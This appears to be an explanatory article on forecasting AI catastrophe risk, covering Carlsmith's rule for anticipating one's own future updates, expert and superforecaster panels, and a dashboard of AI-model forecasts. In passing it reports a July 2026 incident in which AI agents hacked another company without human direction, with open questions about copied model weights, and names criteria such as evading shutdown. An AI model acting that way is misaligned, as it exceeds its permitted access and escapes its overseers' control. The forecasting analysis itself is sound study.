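In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then still a future model, will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate before the model's release should therefore be

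0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If she instead says 10%, perhaps because a future model feels abstract, she is ignoring a reaction that she can already predict.

This also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. The chance that an estimate will ever grow k-fold is at most 1/k. If someone at 1% saw a 30% chance of later being at 10%, her expected later estimate would be at least 3%, but it should equal her current 1%. A skeptic at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

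Carlsmith applied the test to his own work. In 2021 he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% once such systems existed. He realized he would be more frightened when facing them than an 8% risk would justify, and he soon more than doubled his overall estimate.

A forecaster can follow the rule and still expect to become somewhat more worried. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill the passengers. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. A sign will appear after a mile if there is no waterfall, so there is an 80% chance that the passengers will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. They can expect that small rise, but not a jump to 50%.

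One reader objected to Carlsmith's suggestion that evidence should usually move people toward the truth. The reader imagined a forecaster who gives disaster a 1% chance each year until 2050 and no chance afterwards. She worries less with each year that passes without disaster, even if disaster comes in the last one. Carlsmith had allowed for such exceptions, which the rule permits.

Carlsmith had written that swings in an estimate are fine as long as the average is right. Another reader thought this was too tolerant of changeable moods, and calculated that a forecaster should give less than a 0.5% chance to moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times. So someone who expects to alternate between two such estimates every week is making a mistake, even if her average is right.

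Carlsmith himself raised the most serious difficulty, that a later fear may be wrong. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand. For AI, he trusts his later self more, because that self will have seen more evidence. This is a judgment he can't derive from the arithmetic. He also warned against keeping an estimate low just to look consistent, since the old estimate may have been a mistake.

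### Whether the events have happened

The July 2026 break-in meets one of the two conditions in the question about power-seeking AI. OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human direction, which is on the question's list of behaviors. The other condition is that the developer tries to disable or destroy the system in response. OpenAI paused training, but that is not clearly an attempt to disable an existing system.

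The 2023 version of the question had a 2030 deadline and set the minimum cost at $10 million. Even a clear Yes would leave the median skeptic's estimate at 0.2%. So a skeptic who hardly changed her estimate after July may have been doing what she had said she would do.

The break-in is weaker evidence on the evaluators' question. Its investigators left open whether agents had copied out any model weights, which falls short of finding that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The rise in AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026 makes one of the cyberattack question's two conditions more likely to be met, but the other requires at least 100 people to be killed or injured.

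There is only thin evidence on whether people move as they said they would. In 2023 the concerned group's median estimate was 20% if the United States adopted a particular set of AI policies and 23% if it didn't, so the group seemed to expect the policies to make little difference. Yet six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited growing attention to AI risk or the prospect of regulation as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent, but part of it could be consistent, because the group already gave the policies a 65% chance of being adopted, while the sudden attention after GPT-4's release may have surprised them.

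McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions resolve from 2030 on, whether forecasters update as they expected to. Meanwhile, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the indicator events, and the risk of extinction if each one does or doesn't happen. Those forecasts will provide a public record to compare with later ones.

### The expert panel and the AI dashboard

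The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's survey from May 19 to June 10, 2026, just before the break-in. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

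The experts' median for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 was 2%. This meant that more than a tenth of the world's population would die within five years. A catastrophe that large would also count as the smaller event, so someone who held both views would give catastrophe a chance of

2% / 62% = 3.2%

if she learned only that the smaller event would happen by 2050. That is about 1.6 times her present estimate. An early event could move her further if she took it as a sign of rapid progress. The panel put the risk by 2050 at 1% if AI progress was slow up to 2030 and at 5% if it was rapid.

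On September 10, after the break-in, the median forecast from four AI models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which publishes these forecasts on a dashboard. Comparing 2% with 6% can't show whether the July incident caused the difference.

People gave the first figure and AI models gave the second. The models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5, which was below the panel's figure, to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The panel also considered deaths over five years, while the dashboard describes an event that kills at least 10% of the population, and the institute calls the two questions only "similar". The dashboard launched in September, so it has no earlier forecast for comparison.

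The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. Even if the break-in had convinced the median expert that progress would be rapid, her forecast would have risen only to 5%, based on the panel's figures. To reach 6%, she would also have had to think rapid progress was more dangerous than she had thought in June.

The panel could show the effect of the incident by answering the same question again, but the institute planned to devote its next survey to the benefits of AI. Researchers can also run the test with AI models, because the same model can answer once with news of an event and once without it.

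The dashboard does include an advance statement of how much a result would move its forecasts. Each model forecast the best score any AI would have on an index of capabilities in March 2027. When each model then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. However, if the dashboard has switched to newer models by March, a change in its figure could again come from the switch.

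### When a warning brings safeguards

Some members of the expert panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any harm became a global catastrophe. If they are right, a first event can show that AI is more dangerous than people thought and still lower the risk of something worse.

Suppose a forecaster compares two futures, one with a serious warning event and one without. In both futures, if AI is dangerous, the risk of catastrophe is 25% without strong safeguards and 10% with them.

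| | Chance that AI is dangerous | Chance of strong safeguards | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning event | 40% | 20% | 8.8% |
| Warning event, strong response | 60% | 80% | 7.8% |
| Warning event, weaker response | 60% | 50% | 10.5% |

The event gives the same evidence of danger in the last two rows, so whether her estimate rises or falls depends on how she expects governments and companies to respond.

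Participants in the 2023 study disagreed about how much an event would move them. When they spent about ten minutes on the question of two increasingly deadly AI events, the median concerned participant gave a 37% risk of catastrophe if the events happened and 23% if they didn't. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17% if the events happened and 23% if they didn't, so the events now pointed to a lower risk. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. An advance statement that changes direction after an hour's thought is a weak guide to how someone will react.

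The concerned group was similarly divided on the question about evaluators. Some thought that a finding of dangerous abilities would mean less time to prepare. Others thought it would show that testing worked and could reveal the problem early enough. One participant expected both a better policy response and faster progress, and couldn't tell which would matter more.

These answers mix what an event reveals with what it causes. New regulation might lower the risk, but it might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to force governments to act. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants allowed for both, so we can't tell from the participants' figures whether regulation itself would help.

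The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count toward the forecast because both models had already been released. But it shows that governments had begun to act before the Hugging Face break-in, so a forecaster who credits the break-in with every later safeguard would overstate its effect.
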